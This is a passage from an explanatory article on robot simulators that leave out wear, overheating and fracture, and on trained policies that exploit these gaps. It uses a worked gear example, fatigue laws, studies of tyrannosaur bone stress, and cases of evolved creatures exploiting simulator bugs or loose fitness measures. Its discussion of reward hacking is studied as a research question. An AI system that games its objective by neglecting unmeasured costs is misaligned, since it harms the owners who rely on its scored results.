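# Missing wear and damage models in simulators as a source of learned exploits

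## What a robot simulator computes and what it leaves out

A robot simulator is a program that computes, step by step, how a body moves under forces. Engineers train robot controllers in simulators instead of in the real world, and researchers in animation and biomechanics use them to train simulated animals and people. A fall in a simulator does no damage, and one computer can run thousands of bodies at once. But most simulators don't model motors overheating, gears stripping, bones breaking or muscles tiring, so training can produce behaviour that scores well in the simulator but would wreck the machine or injure the body outside it. Such behaviour is an exploit if it scores higher because of something the simulator leaves out or gets wrong, and the damage is a side effect if it earns no score and occurs only because nothing discourages it.

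Two families of software recur in this field. One is Google DeepMind's MuJoCo, and the other is NVIDIA's Isaac Gym and its successor Isaac Lab, which run the PhysX physics engine on a graphics processor (GPU). According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), moving the whole computation onto the GPU cut training times from days to hours. NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research jointly develop a newer engine, Newton (NVIDIA, *Announcing Newton, an Open Source Physics Engine for Robotics Simulation*).

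### One simulation step

Simulated time advances in steps of a few milliseconds. At the start of a step the policy, the learned rule that turns what the body senses into actions, receives measurements such as joint angles and speeds. It returns an action, usually one number for each joint. In many legged robots this number is a target angle, and a simple controller converts it into a torque (a turning force):

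τ = k_p (θ_target − θ) − k_d ω

Here θ is the joint's current angle and ω is its speed. The stiffness k_p pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the damping k_d slows it down. With a stiffness of 100 newton metres per radian, a joint at rest 0.8 radians from its target gets a torque of 80 newton metres. If the motor model caps torque at 50 newton metres, the joint gets 50 instead.

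The simulator then works out how the body accelerates. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of its documentation on the underlying mathematics, gives the equation of motion as

M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

where M describes how mass is distributed over the joints, a is the acceleration, c collects gravity and the effects of rotation, and τ now stands for all the applied torques. The remaining term holds the contact forces f, which Jᵀ translates into their effect on each joint. Finding f is the hard part. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, so that a foot may sink a little into the floor, and a contact solver searches for the set of forces that best satisfies the contact and friction rules at all the touching points together. Once it has f, the simulator solves for a, adds a times the length of the step to the velocities, and uses the new velocities to move the positions forward. Then the next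 step begins.

The simulator carries positions and velocities from one step to the next, along with an internal state for some actuators (the motors or muscles that drive the joints), but it doesn't carry over contact forces. If a leg lands with ten times the force that would snap a real one, the solver computes that force correctly and uses it to make the body bounce. At the next step, the leg has the same mass, shape and stiffness as before. The landing affects only the robot's motion unless someone adds a variable to record it.

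### Reward, episodes and two kinds of search

One trial in the simulator, called an episode, usually lasts seconds, and a reset then returns the body to a starting position. Training maximises the total reward over the episode. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward for a standard test problem, the Gymnasium Ant, in which a four-legged body has to move forward as quickly as possible. The Ant earns points for staying upright and moving forward, and loses points for large actions. An optional penalty for large external forces on the body is the only term that relates to impact damage. The simulated body is also oddly light for its size, at about 75 cm tall and 0.9 kg. Lupu and colleagues built a physical version at a third of the scale, and it weighed 1.2 kg.

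Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train robot policies. The policy is normally a neural network, and its first actions are close to random. The algorithm runs many episodes, varies the actions at random, and compares the reward that followed each action with an estimate of what usually follows in that situation. It then adjusts the network to make actions that beat the estimate more likely. In the common "model-free" form, the algorithm learns only from sampled outcomes, not from the simulator's equations. This takes an enormous number of samples, so simulation speed matters a great deal.

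An evolutionary algorithm runs each candidate in a population through one or more episodes in the simulator and computes its score, called fitness. It discards most of the low scorers and fills the next generation with altered copies of the rest, sometimes mixing two parents. A candidate can describe a body as well as a controller, so evolution can lengthen a leg or thin a bone while it improves the gait. A missing limit therefore affects the design too. In a simulator where bones never break, thinning a bone makes the body lighter without any risk of fracture.

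### What current simulators include

The table sets out the usual contents of a general-purpose simulator. Most entries on the right have exceptions somewhere, because users can write extensions.

| Part | What the simulator normally computes | What it normally omits |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid links | Mass, inertia, position, velocity | Internal stress, material fatigue, fracture |
| Contacts | Contact forces, and friction from a coefficient the user sets | Worn soles, dents, bruises |
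| Motors | Torque, with caps on torque and speed | Winding temperature, protective shutdown, burn-out |
| Gears | Gear ratio, friction, sometimes play between the teeth | Tooth wear and breakage |
| Muscles | Activation, length, speed, force | Fatigue, strain, tearing |
| Sensing | Joint angles, contact forces | Pain |

Developers have refined the motor more than any other part. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators* covers idealised motors, motors whose available torque falls with speed, motors that respond late, and neural networks trained on recordings from real actuators. None of the listed types models temperature or wear. For the older Isaac Gym, a reply to aart.stuurman in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *carb::gym::GymDofProperties documentation* lists a joint's properties as its range, maximum speed, maximum effort, stiffness, damping and friction.

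Even the torque cap applies only if someone sets it. In Isaac Lab, the constructor's default effort limit is infinity, although the robot's description file normally supplies a real value. When Isaac Sim 6.2.0, the application underneath Isaac Lab, exports a robot to the common URDF file format, it writes an effort limit of 1,000,000 for motorised joints that have no limit, according to NVIDIA's *Release notes*.

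A torque cap also ignores how long the motor holds the torque. NVIDIA's *Articulation Joint Drive Performance Envelope* limits a PhysX joint with two straight lines, one lowering the available torque as speed rises and the other lowering the top speed as torque rises. NVIDIA notes that heat often sets a real motor's maximum torque, and that this maximum depends on how long the motor must hold it, but the envelope leaves temperature out. *Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 16 kg two-legged robot and lists peak and sustained torque ratings for each of its motors. For one type, these are 45.3 and 18.9 newton metres. A simulator that caps torque at 45.3 lets a policy hold that torque for the whole episode, while a cap of 18.9 rules out short bursts that the real motor could deliver safely.

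MuJoCo has recently gone further by adding a direct-current motor actuator with an optional winding temperature. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) dates the actuator to version 3.7.0, of 14 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* explains that current heats the copper winding and raises its resistance, so the motor delivers less torque at a given voltage. Heating copper by 80 degrees raises its resistance by about 31 per cent, which reduces a stalled motor's torque by roughly a quarter. This effect is mild, and the simulated motor has no temperature at which it fails. Real actuators protect themselves by cutting their current limit as they near their maximum temperature, but Google DeepMind lists this step as not modelled. MuJoCo can also simulate play in the gearbox, as a fixed setting that does not widen with use. The changelog entries from version 3.8.0 to version 3.11.0, of July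 2026, add no model of wear, fatigue or fracture.

Newton starts with a simpler motor model. Newton's *Actuators* describes an actuator built from a delay, a controller, and one or more clamps that limit the torque. The developers state that the first version of this library models neither friction nor thermal effects in the actuator and has no gears. NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators*, a later guide that covers use in both Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, describes the same structure, with built-in clamps for maximum effort, speed and joint position. Users can model heat themselves by writing another clamp that tightens as an estimated temperature rises.

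The computation chapter of MuJoCo's version 3.1.2 documentation describes a single internal state for muscles, activation, which follows the control signal with a short lag. A simulated muscle that has contracted a thousand times therefore responds as it did the first time.

### Why damage is usually missing

Most damage develops slowly. A motor may take minutes to overheat and a gear tooth many thousands of cycles to crack, while an episode lasts seconds. Resetting the body after each episode would erase slow damage even if the simulator computed it. Liao and colleagues report more than 90,000 simulation steps per second on a single GPU. If each step were 5 milliseconds long, an hour of training at that rate would contain almost nineteen days of movement, but no simulated body would accumulate more than one episode of it. A temperature variable that returns to room temperature every ten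 seconds will seldom reach a dangerous value, so anyone who adds one must also decide how warm or worn the body is at the start of each episode.

Damage is also specific to each part. A simulator needs a rigid link's mass and inertia to move it, and a design file can supply both. Simulating a break requires data on where stress concentrates in the link and what the material tolerates. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety et al., 2026), which criticises existing simulators for ignoring damage and offers an add-on called DamageSim, points out that specialised programs compute fracture, but from detailed material properties that robotics simulators do not hold. Much of the information is hard to find even for motors. Google DeepMind notes that manufacturers' datasheets do not typically list the coefficient for heat losses in a motor's iron core.

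Computing time is another obstacle. A rigid-body model doesn't represent the inside of a link. Finding the stress there means dividing the link into many small pieces and solving for the forces between them, and training on thousands of bodies multiplies that work. Liao and colleagues observe that modelling motor dynamics and communication delays already takes more computation and smaller time steps. They designed their robot to suit the simulator. They left out springs and dampers, which can absorb large impacts in a real leg but are hard to simulate quickly, and relied on strong aluminium and steel parts to withstand the impacts. A better method of calculation can sometimes reduce the computing time. Google DeepMind's motor model includes a detailed friction law that would need steps of about a microsecond under the simplest method, but an exact formula for each step removes the need for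 such small steps.

These reasons don't mean that damage is unimportant to the result. Lupu and colleagues designed a physical Ant that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour. They designed it to withstand substantial wear from the learning itself, with 3D-printed parts that are quick to replace, and they warn that the cheaper motors for the same robot wear and overheat more easily.

### Damage models, damage costs and safety factors

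The omissions matter most in sim-to-real transfer, when a policy trained in a simulator is run on a real robot. One way engineers prepare policies for this is domain randomisation, which varies settings such as friction and mass during training so that the policy does not depend on one value. This method can vary only quantities that the simulator includes.

A damage model is a set of equations that estimates heat, stress, wear, fatigue or injury from the simulated motion. If the model only records these estimates, it has no effect on training. A damage penalty makes damage count against the policy, either through a term in the reward or through a rule of the simulator, such as ending the episode when a bone breaks. Researchers often use a damage penalty without a damage model. For example, the Ant's optional penalty on external forces discourages hard contact without estimating the damage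 it would do.

Engineers express the margin before failure as a safety factor, the load at which a part fails divided by the highest load it meets in use. A gear that fails at 60 newton metres and meets at most 20 has a safety factor of 3. A value below 1 means that the part breaks. An ordinary simulator can supply the highest load in use. Isaac Sim 6.2.0, for instance, added a way to read the force and torque passing into each joint when Newton is the physics engine. The failure load has to come from outside the simulator, from a manufacturer's rating or a test that loads the part until it fails.

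## Why training pushes policies past limits the simulator lacks

Anyone who has to pay for repairs wants a robot that does its job and also lasts. For a given load x, such as the peak torque at a joint, the true objective is

J(x) = R(x) − D(x)

where R is the reward and D is the cost of the damage in the same units. A simulator without a damage model computes only R. As long as a higher load earns more reward, training raises the load until it meets a limit that the simulator does contain, such as a torque cap or a foot that starts to slip. The best load for the owner is usually lower. It lies where one more unit of load adds as much to the repair bill as to the reward, and training has no information about the repair bill.

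This argument holds only if higher loads increase the reward and no other reward term discourages them. Both conditions are met when a robot is rewarded for running as fast as it can. But a robot rewarded for balancing on the spot gains little from pushing harder, and a penalty on effort may be enough to keep the load down. Training must also be good enough to find the high-load behaviour, so a better algorithm can produce a more destructive policy from the same simulator and reward.

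### An invented example with one gear

Consider an imaginary robot with one motor and one gear. Its speed is 0.1τ metres per second, where τ is the peak torque in newton metres, and the motor model caps τ at 20. At every step the robot earns a reward equal to its speed. Every step also uses up a fraction of the gear's life:

wear per step = (τ/10)⁹ × 10⁻⁶

The simulator doesn't compute wear, so the reward rises linearly with torque and training settles at the cap of 20 newton metres, where the robot moves at 2 metres per second. Doubling the torque from 10 to 20 multiplies the wear by 2⁹, or 512, so a real gear that lasts a million steps at 10 newton metres would last about 1,950 at 20. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, that is just under ten seconds.

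Now suppose that replacing the gear costs 100,000 reward units, and that training subtracts this cost in proportion to the wear. The net reward per step becomes

0.1τ − 100,000 × (τ/10)⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.1τ − 0.1 (τ/10)⁹

Setting the derivative to zero gives (τ/10)⁸ = 10/9, so the best torque is about 10.1 newton metres. The speed falls by half, to about 1 metre per second, and the gear lasts about 890,000 steps, or 74 minutes. The robot travels about 4.5 kilometres on one gear, compared with 20 metres at full torque.

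Early in training, the missing wear penalty makes no difference. As the torque rises from 5 to 10 newton metres, the robot gets faster and the net reward, which subtracts wear, also rises. The net reward starts to fall above 10.1 newton metres and reaches zero at about 13.3. At 20 newton metres, the robot earns 2 units per step but causes 51 units of gear wear. An engineer who watched only the simulator's score would see steady improvement throughout.

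The repair cost doesn't have to be exact. Multiplying it by ten lowers the best torque to 7.6 newton metres, and dividing it by ten raises the best torque to 13.5. But a cost below about 430 units has no effect on the policy, because the extra speed is worth more than the extra wear all the way up to the cap.

### Why wear rises so steeply with load

A ninth power looks extreme, but steep power laws are normal in material fatigue, the gradual weakening of a part under repeated loads that are each too small to break it. Engineers describe fatigue with Basquin's law:

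N = A S⁻ᵐ

In the fatigue equation N = A/S^m, N is the number of load cycles a part survives, S is the size of the load, and A and m are constants that engineers fit to tests. According to *Modeling the Fatigue Behavior of Amorphous Polymers* (2026), m usually lies between 3 and 12, so doubling the load divides a part's life by a factor of 8 to about 4,000.

Kun, Carmona and colleagues (2008), in *Universality behind Basquin's law of fatigue*, show how a power law between load and lifetime can arise. They model a material as a bundle of fibres that share the load equally. Each fibre accumulates damage at a rate proportional to its load raised to a power γ, and breaks when the damage passes its own threshold. The surviving fibres then carry more load each, so damage speeds up until the whole bundle fails. In the simplest version, without healing or sudden breaks, the bundle's lifetime is proportional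 to the external load raised to the power −γ, with the same γ as for damage in a single fibre. The full model closely fits measured lifetimes of asphalt samples, but it doesn't predict γ, which still has to be found by testing the particular part.

The argument depends heavily on the exponent m. The table repeats the gear example for three values of m, with the same repair cost.

| Exponent m | Gear life at 20 Nm (steps) | Best torque with repair cost (Nm) | Gear life at best torque (steps) |
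|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | 18.3 | 164,000 |
| 9 | 1,950 | 10.1 | 890,000 |
| 12 | 240 | 9.8 | 1,220,000 |

Leaving out wear barely matters when the exponent is 3, because the best torque is close to the cap even with wear included, but when the exponent is 9 or 12, a policy that runs at the torque cap destroys the gear within seconds.

Real gears also have limits at both ends of the curve. *Nonlinear Analysis of Gear-Fatigue-Damage Under Variable Load* (Vietze, Pellkofer and Stahl, 2024) applies Basquin's law to gear teeth only between the endurance limit and the static strength. A single load above the static strength will most likely break the gear. Engineers treat a load below the endurance limit as harmless for a set number of cycles, usually between 6 and 100 million. The imaginary gear has neither limit. If its static strength were below 20 newton metres, the policy would break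 it at the first step.

A robot's loads also vary from moment to moment. The standard way to combine them, the Palmgren–Miner rule, adds up fractions of life. If a gear can survive 10,000 cycles at some load, then 1,000 cycles at that load use up a tenth of its life, and the gear fails when the fractions add up to 1. The wear formula in the example works the same way, but it simplifies by counting each simulation step as one load cycle, while a real gear tooth takes one load cycle per revolution. The rule ignores the order of the loads, although order affects gear life. In tests on steel gears, Vietze and colleagues found that the average damage sum at failure was 32 per cent higher when an overload came at the start of a gear's life than when it came in the middle. But a more complicated rule that takes order into account predicted failure no better overall. The simple rule is also convenient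 for a simulator because it needs only one running total for each part.

### Results from control theory and economics

Optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing the best inputs to a moving system, makes the argument more precise. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) considers systems whose motion responds in proportion to the action, as a joint's acceleration responds to torque. If the reward doesn't penalize actions, the graph of value against action at any moment is a straight line, because each extra unit of push adds the same amount. A straight line is highest at one end of its range, so the best action is full power in one direction or the other, unless the line is flat. Engineers call this bang-bang control. If the reward subtracts the square of the action, the graph is a curve whose peak can lie anywhere in the range.

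Seyde and colleagues then tested whether trained policies behave like this. They took standard simulated tasks, such as walking and running, and replaced the usual policy with one that could output only the minimum or maximum action on each joint. Across four learning algorithms, the restricted policies generally scored about as well as the usual ones. The usual policies could choose any value but also mostly chose extremes, especially on the walking and four-legged running tasks. The exception, which fits the theory, was a task where a cart swings up a pole and then balances it. The reward in that task penalized large actions, and the policy used full force for the swing and almost none for the balancing.

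These results concern the size of the action, and a large action isn't always a damaging one. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose objective counts only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. A shared constraint limits how high the attributes can all go. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

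In the gear example, the reward includes speed but not gear life, so training drives gear life down to the lowest value the torque cap allows. Raising the cap to 40 newton metres would cut gear life to under four steps. But the theorem depends on the trade-off between speed and gear life. If wearing out the gear faster didn't increase speed, training wouldn't favour it.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a similar conclusion about employees in 1991: people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a version of this result for AI agents that divide limited effort among several qualities of their work. The agent in that paper partly shares the true objective, so it neglects an unmeasured quality but doesn't necessarily abandon it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's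 harsher result is a better fit for a robot policy that starts from random actions and learns only from reward, because that policy has no other incentive to protect its gears. Wang and Huang also show that, other things being equal, a measured quality gets too little effort if the reward underweights it. A policy will therefore put too little effort into avoiding damage if the damage penalty is too small.

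A reward can also protect a part by accident. Suppose the imaginary robot's reward includes no repair cost but subtracts 0.005τ² per step for effort. Its best torque is then 10 newton metres, and the gear lasts a million steps. The effort term doesn't depend on the gear, so if the designer swapped in a weaker gear that wore at 5 newton metres as the old one did at 10, the policy would still use 10, and the new gear would fail after about 1,950 steps. Similarly, a reward for matching a speed of 1 metre per second would remove any gain from going above 10 newton metres, but this would protect the gear only if the commanded speed happened to suit it.

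### Missing damage, numerical bugs and misspecified fitness

Koos and colleagues, who study the transfer of evolved robot gaits to real machines, argue that the fittest solutions in simulation often exploit badly modelled phenomena. Damage is one such phenomenon when the simulator leaves it out. A policy that exploits this omission moves the robot in ways that are physically possible, at least for a while. The imaginary robot could really run at 2 metres per second until its gear failed. A numerical bug, however, can produce motion that no real body could manage even for a moment.

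*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes several such bugs. In the 1990s the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, including both their bodies and their controllers. Some of the swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. Sims's simulator used the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each time step. This works well for slow motion, but fast motion makes the errors build up, and here they added energy.

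A mass on a spring shows why speed matters so much. The simplest form of the Euler method multiplies the energy of the mass by 1 + (ωh)² at each step, where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second. The energy should stay constant, but with steps of 0.01 seconds, it grows by about 1 per cent every second at 1 radian per second and is multiplied by 2.7 every second at 10 radians per second. Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different bug, an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a video with outtakes of such exploits.

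Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that small robots were more stable. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator corrected this with a strong upward force, and repeated corrections made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping on ground contact and changed how the simulator calculated step length. Shorter steps help against errors of this kind but not against a missing damage model, because solving the same equations more exactly still leaves out fracture and wear.

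Sometimes the physics is right but the fitness function measures the wrong thing. Sims first scored land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping to evolve walkers. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault to travel further. A real pole would also move as it fell, so a better simulator would not have helped. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

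Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. His first fitness measure was the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times higher. They had heavy "heads" on long thin poles and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

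These categories can overlap. Falling from a height would damage many real bodies. If impacts could break Sims's tall creatures and end the trial, the somersaults might also have scored lower. In that case, the exploit depended on both a loose fitness measure and missing damage. The evolved aircraft brakes that Lehman and colleagues describe combine the problems differently, because a number overflow hid the force that the fitness measure was meant to limit.

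The closest parallel to missing damage in Lehman and colleagues' collection is a lens system designed by an evolutionary algorithm. It performed twice as well as two earlier designs and met every formal requirement, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick, and the requirements did not limit thickness. The stories were chosen from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", so they show that such exploits occur but not how often.

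### Telling an exploit from a side effect

A trained policy can damage a robot without gaining any reward from the damage. Suppose the imaginary robot earns full reward for averaging 1 metre per second over an episode. It can hold a steady 10 newton metres or alternate between 5 and 15. Both policies produce the same average speed and score, but wear rises so steeply with torque that the alternating policy wears out a gear in about 52,000 steps, compared with a million for the steady one. Without a wear penalty, which policy training finds depends on chance, and the extra wear from the alternating policy is a side effect.

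One can tell the two apart by adding the missing limit, retraining, and checking whether the best achievable score falls. Both scores must use the original reward, without the damage penalty, because the penalty alone would lower the score. In the speed example, the robot's best score drops from 2 to about 1 once the simulator includes wear, so the fast policy was an exploit. In the steady-speed example, retraining removes the alternating torque without changing the score.

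How large a damage penalty has to be depends on whether the damaging behaviour earns extra reward. The alternating policy earns no more than the steady one, so even a tiny penalty for wear makes the steady policy better. Removing an exploit that makes the robot faster takes a larger penalty, because it has to outweigh the reward for the lost speed. With a repair penalty of 100 units, for example, a robot rewarded for speed would still run at 20 newton metres.

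The test can give a wrong answer in practice because training doesn't always find the best policy. When Seyde and colleagues penalized large and abrupt actions in a four-legged running task, the policies became smoother but scored lower on the original reward, which is what an exploit would produce. However, in versions of their tasks where reward was rare, penalizing large actions made the usual policies stop exploring and get no reward, even though policies restricted to extreme actions still solved the tasks. A lower score after retraining can therefore mean that the penalty made learning harder. Starting the retraining from the old policy and tightening the limit gradually would reduce this risk. If the score rises after retraining, the original training missed the best policy, since a limit can only remove options.

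The limit also has to be realistic. A torque cap of 5 newton metres would lower the imaginary robot's top speed no matter how much its gear could withstand, so we could learn nothing about wear from the drop. The simulated tyrannosaur is a clearer case because researchers based the limit on its bone stress on estimates of what bone can withstand, and under that limit it could no longer run.

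## Bone and brick strength in evolved walkers and structures

Earlier biomechanical models put the top running speed of *Tyrannosaurus rex* anywhere from 5 to 15 metres per second, according to Sellers, Pond and colleagues (2017) in *Investigating the running abilities of Tyrannosaurus rex using stress-constrained multibody dynamic analysis*. They attribute much of this range to uncertainty about muscle, which almost never fossilises. Bone does fossilise, so a limit on bone stress can rule out some of the faster estimates. Two members of the same group had simulated a running tyrannosaur ten years earlier without such a limit, and comparing the two projects provides a clear test of what happens when a simulator includes material failure.

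### A tyrannosaur with unbreakable bones

*Estimating dinosaur maximum running speeds using evolutionary robotics* (Sellers and Manning, 2007) simulated three living two-legged species and five extinct ones. Each model moved only forwards, backwards, up and down, and had a rigid trunk, two legs of three segments each, and 12 muscles. A genetic algorithm (a type of evolutionary algorithm) chose each candidate's stride duration and five activation levels per muscle for half a stride, 61 numbers in all. The left and right legs swapped activation levels for the other half. Fitness was the distance covered in a fixed time (five seconds for the tyrannosaur), so a candidate that fell over scored badly. Each species needed at least a million simulated runs.

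The 6,000 kg tyrannosaur reached 8.0 metres per second, or about 29 km/h. The simulated living species ran a little slower than their published speeds, with the ostrich at 15.4 metres per second against 17, the emu at 13.3 against 14, and the human at 7.9 against 10. These comparisons support the muscle model, but they can't show whether a six-tonne skeleton would withstand the gait, because none of the three living animals weighed more than 71 kg.

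Adding 50 per cent more muscle made the simulated tyrannosaur about 60 per cent faster, while halving the muscle left it unable to keep moving. The simulation therefore gave a lower limit on muscle but no upper one. Sellers and Manning suggested finding an upper limit by calculating the loads on the bones at high speed and comparing them with those in living animals.

Sellers and colleagues later estimated the stress in the thigh bone for the 2007 runs from the forces at the joints. The ostrich's bone was well within its limits, but the tyrannosaur's would probably have passed 200 megapascals (MPa), roughly the stress at which bone yields.

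This kind of check can reject a gait, but it can't show how fast the animal could have run. The genetic algorithm selected only for speed, and stresses were calculated afterwards, so the search would have discarded a slightly slower gait even if it loaded the legs far less. The search has to include the stress limit to find the fastest gait that the bones can survive. Joint forces alone also don't give the full load on a bone, because muscles pull on it and the leg has its own inertia.

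### Including bone stress in the search

The 2017 model came from a laser scan of a skeleton. It weighed 7,207 kg and had 15 rigid segments and 58 hindlimb muscles. Sellers and colleagues set the muscle mass at half the body mass, the highest value they considered plausible, so that weak muscles would not limit the model. An automated search again chose the timing and strength of the muscle contractions. Finding one stable gait took about 5,000 processor-core hours. Later searches started from the best gaits already found, a method the group calls gait morphing.

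Sellers and colleagues measured the load inside each leg bone by cutting the segment in two at mid-shaft and rejoining the halves with a fixed joint. The simulator has to calculate the force and torque that hold this joint together, and these give the load at the middle of the bone. That load includes muscle forces and inertia as well as the forces from neighbouring joints.

The stress at the bone's surface is the sum of compression and bending. For bending in one direction, the formula is

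σ = F/A + M y / I

where F is the force along the bone, A is the area of bone in the cross-section, M is the bending torque, and y is the distance from the centre of the bone to its surface. I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. The full version handles bending in two directions and an irregular outline.

Bending usually matters much more than compression. Sellers and colleagues used an average femur wall thickness of 38 per cent of the bone's radius. In a round thigh bone 20 cm across with walls of that proportion, a force of twice the animal's weight straight down the shaft would cause a stress of about 7 MPa. The same force acting 30 cm to one side of the shaft would add about 63 MPa of bending stress. An animal can therefore reduce the stress a great deal by changing its posture, even if it hits the ground just as hard. Most of the stress in the tyrannosaur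 simulations also came from bending.

The simulator smoothed the stress signal and failed any run in which the peak passed a set limit. Stress below the limit carried no penalty. The team ran more than 200 optimisations at different limits. The table compares the limits with a yield strength of 200 MPa.

| Limit on peak stress (MPa) | Lowest safety factor allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 800 | 0.5 and 0.25 | Almost identical runs, with peak stress below 400 MPa |
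| Just above 200 | About 1 | Top speed of about 7.7 m/s |
| 150 | 1.3 | Little loss of speed |
| 100 | 2 | Much slower, with a foot always on the ground |

Top speed fell steeply below 150 MPa. The body and muscles were the same at every limit, so this comparison isolates the effect of the limit much better than one between the 2007 and 2017 models, which differed in weight, muscles and number of segments.

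The results also separate an exploit from a side effect. Lowering the stress limit from 400 to 150 MPa slowed the model only slightly, so any stress above 150 MPa was mostly a side effect that a slightly different gait could avoid. Below 150 MPa, the model could reduce stress only by slowing down. The speed it lost there had come from an exploit, because it depended on bones that could take more load than the limit allowed. Checking stress only after the search would have rejected the unrestricted gait under a 150 MPa limit without revealing that another gait was nearly as fast and passed.

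### Walking, running and the Froude number

To compare animals of different sizes, biologists use the Froude number:

Fr = u² / (g h)

where u is forward speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is hip height. In a stiff-legged walk, the hip swings over the planted foot along an arc of radius h. Staying on the arc requires a downward acceleration of u²/h, and gravity can supply no more than g. Above a Froude number of 1 the body would leave the arc, so 1 is the usual upper limit for walking.

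With the stress limit at 100 MPa, the tyrannosaur's Froude number was 1.0, compared with 2.1 for the 2007 tyrannosaur without a stress limit. For a hip 3 metres above the ground, a Froude number of 1.0 is about 5.4 metres per second, or 20 km/h.

The slower gait was a walk by the traditional definition, because each foot was on the ground for more than half of the stride and the body was never in the air. But a walking animal normally saves energy by trading height for speed, like a pendulum, and the simulated tyrannosaur hardly did so, since it kept its body almost level. Sellers and colleagues suggest that this may have been "grounded running", a gait common in birds, in which the body moves as in a run but at least one foot is always on the ground. They also point out that fitness measured only speed, so the search did not select for an efficient walk.

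According to the group, stress jumps between walking and running because a running animal spends part of each stride in the air. Its legs have less time on the ground to support the same weight, so the force during each contact must be higher. In a slow walk, the two legs also share the load for much of the stride.

### How much margin a tyrannosaur needed

The conclusion that *T. rex* could not run depends on the limit set on bone stress. Sellers and colleagues considered 100 MPa realistic because the leg bones of many running animals reach only 25 to 50 per cent of their failure stress, a safety factor of 2 to 4. They argue that running would have been impossible even with a somewhat smaller safety factor than living animals have. Their speed results make this less certain, since the model lost little speed with a limit of 150 MPa, where the safety factor was still 1.3.

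Hutchinson (2021), in *The evolutionary biomechanics of locomotor function in giant land animals*, warns against treating a safety factor of 2 to 4 as a constant. An early study gave an elephant a safety factor of about 2, but it assumed that the peak force on a hind leg was 57 per cent of body weight. Later measurements put the force at about 100 per cent, which lowers the safety factor to about 1. The strain in racehorses' lower leg bones approaches the failure point near top speed, although their safety factor is above 2 at moderate speeds. If a tyrannosaur took similar risks in a short sprint, the right stress limit would be closer to 200 MPa than to 100, and the simulation would not rule out a speed of 7.7 metres per second. But an animal that regularly ran with so little margin might break a leg on one bad step. Pain, which some simulations of humans penalise, might also slow a living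 animal before its bones reached that limit.

Other simplifications push the answer in both directions:

- The joints only bent and straightened, and the whole model moved in a plane, so the calculation left out sideways bending. Including it would probably raise the stress and lower the top speed.
- Trunk and tail formed one rigid piece. Demuth, Herbst and colleagues (2023), in *Modern three-dimensional digital methods for studying locomotor biomechanics in tetrapods*, describe a simulation of the small dinosaur *Coelophysis* in which the tail's three-dimensional motion helped to control the body's rotation.
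- The model had no soft tissue to cushion landings. To compensate, the team smoothed the stress signal with a 5 hertz filter, which removes most of the height of a spike lasting a few hundredths of a second. A gait with sharp impacts could therefore pass the test.
- Real ligaments and tendons can brace a bone against bending. Sellers and colleagues say that including them might reduce peak stress substantially, which would allow a faster gait.
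- The search may have missed better gaits, and the team expects improved algorithms to find some.

The thickness of the bone walls has little effect on the calculated bending stress. Sellers and colleagues had no CT scan of this skeleton, so they estimated the thickness from published data on other tyrannosaurs. At high speed the greatest stress was in the metatarsals, the long bones between ankle and toes, where the estimated wall thickness was 60 per cent of the bone's radius. Material near the centre of a bone adds little resistance to bending, so in a round bone, reducing the wall thickness from 60 to 50 per cent of the radius would raise the bending stress by about 4 per cent. The beam formula causes a larger error, about 10 per cent on average compared with a detailed calculation that divides the bone into small pieces.

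Reviewers agree more about *T. rex*'s low speed than about its cause. Hutchinson ranks the 2017 simulation among the most sophisticated of its kind but has "lingering concerns" about unknown inputs and about how well such simulations predict real movement. He leaves open the possibility of a grounded run or even brief periods in the air. Falkingham (2025), in *Reconstructing dinosaur locomotion*, finds that most muscle-based studies support a slower *T. rex*. In one of those studies, Hutchinson and Mariano Garcia calculated in 2002 that fast running would have required an unreasonable amount of leg muscle. Elephants, a rough comparison, reach about 7 metres per second and never have all four feet off the ground.

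Nobody has yet tested the whole method on a living animal by predicting its top speed from a bone-stress limit and comparing the prediction with measured speeds and bone strains. Sellers and colleagues call for such experiments, and Falkingham also wants researchers to combine limits from bone mechanics with tests on living species. Until then, the simulation gives strong evidence that a strength limit changes the best gait, but weaker evidence about what the tyrannosaur's limit was.

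### LEGO structures with joints that fail

Strength predictions are much easier to test on plastic bricks than on dinosaurs. In the late 1990s, Funes and Pollack, computer scientists at Brandeis University, evolved LEGO structures in a simulator and then built some of them. The simulator predicted whether a design would hold, and the program printed an assembly plan for the successful ones.

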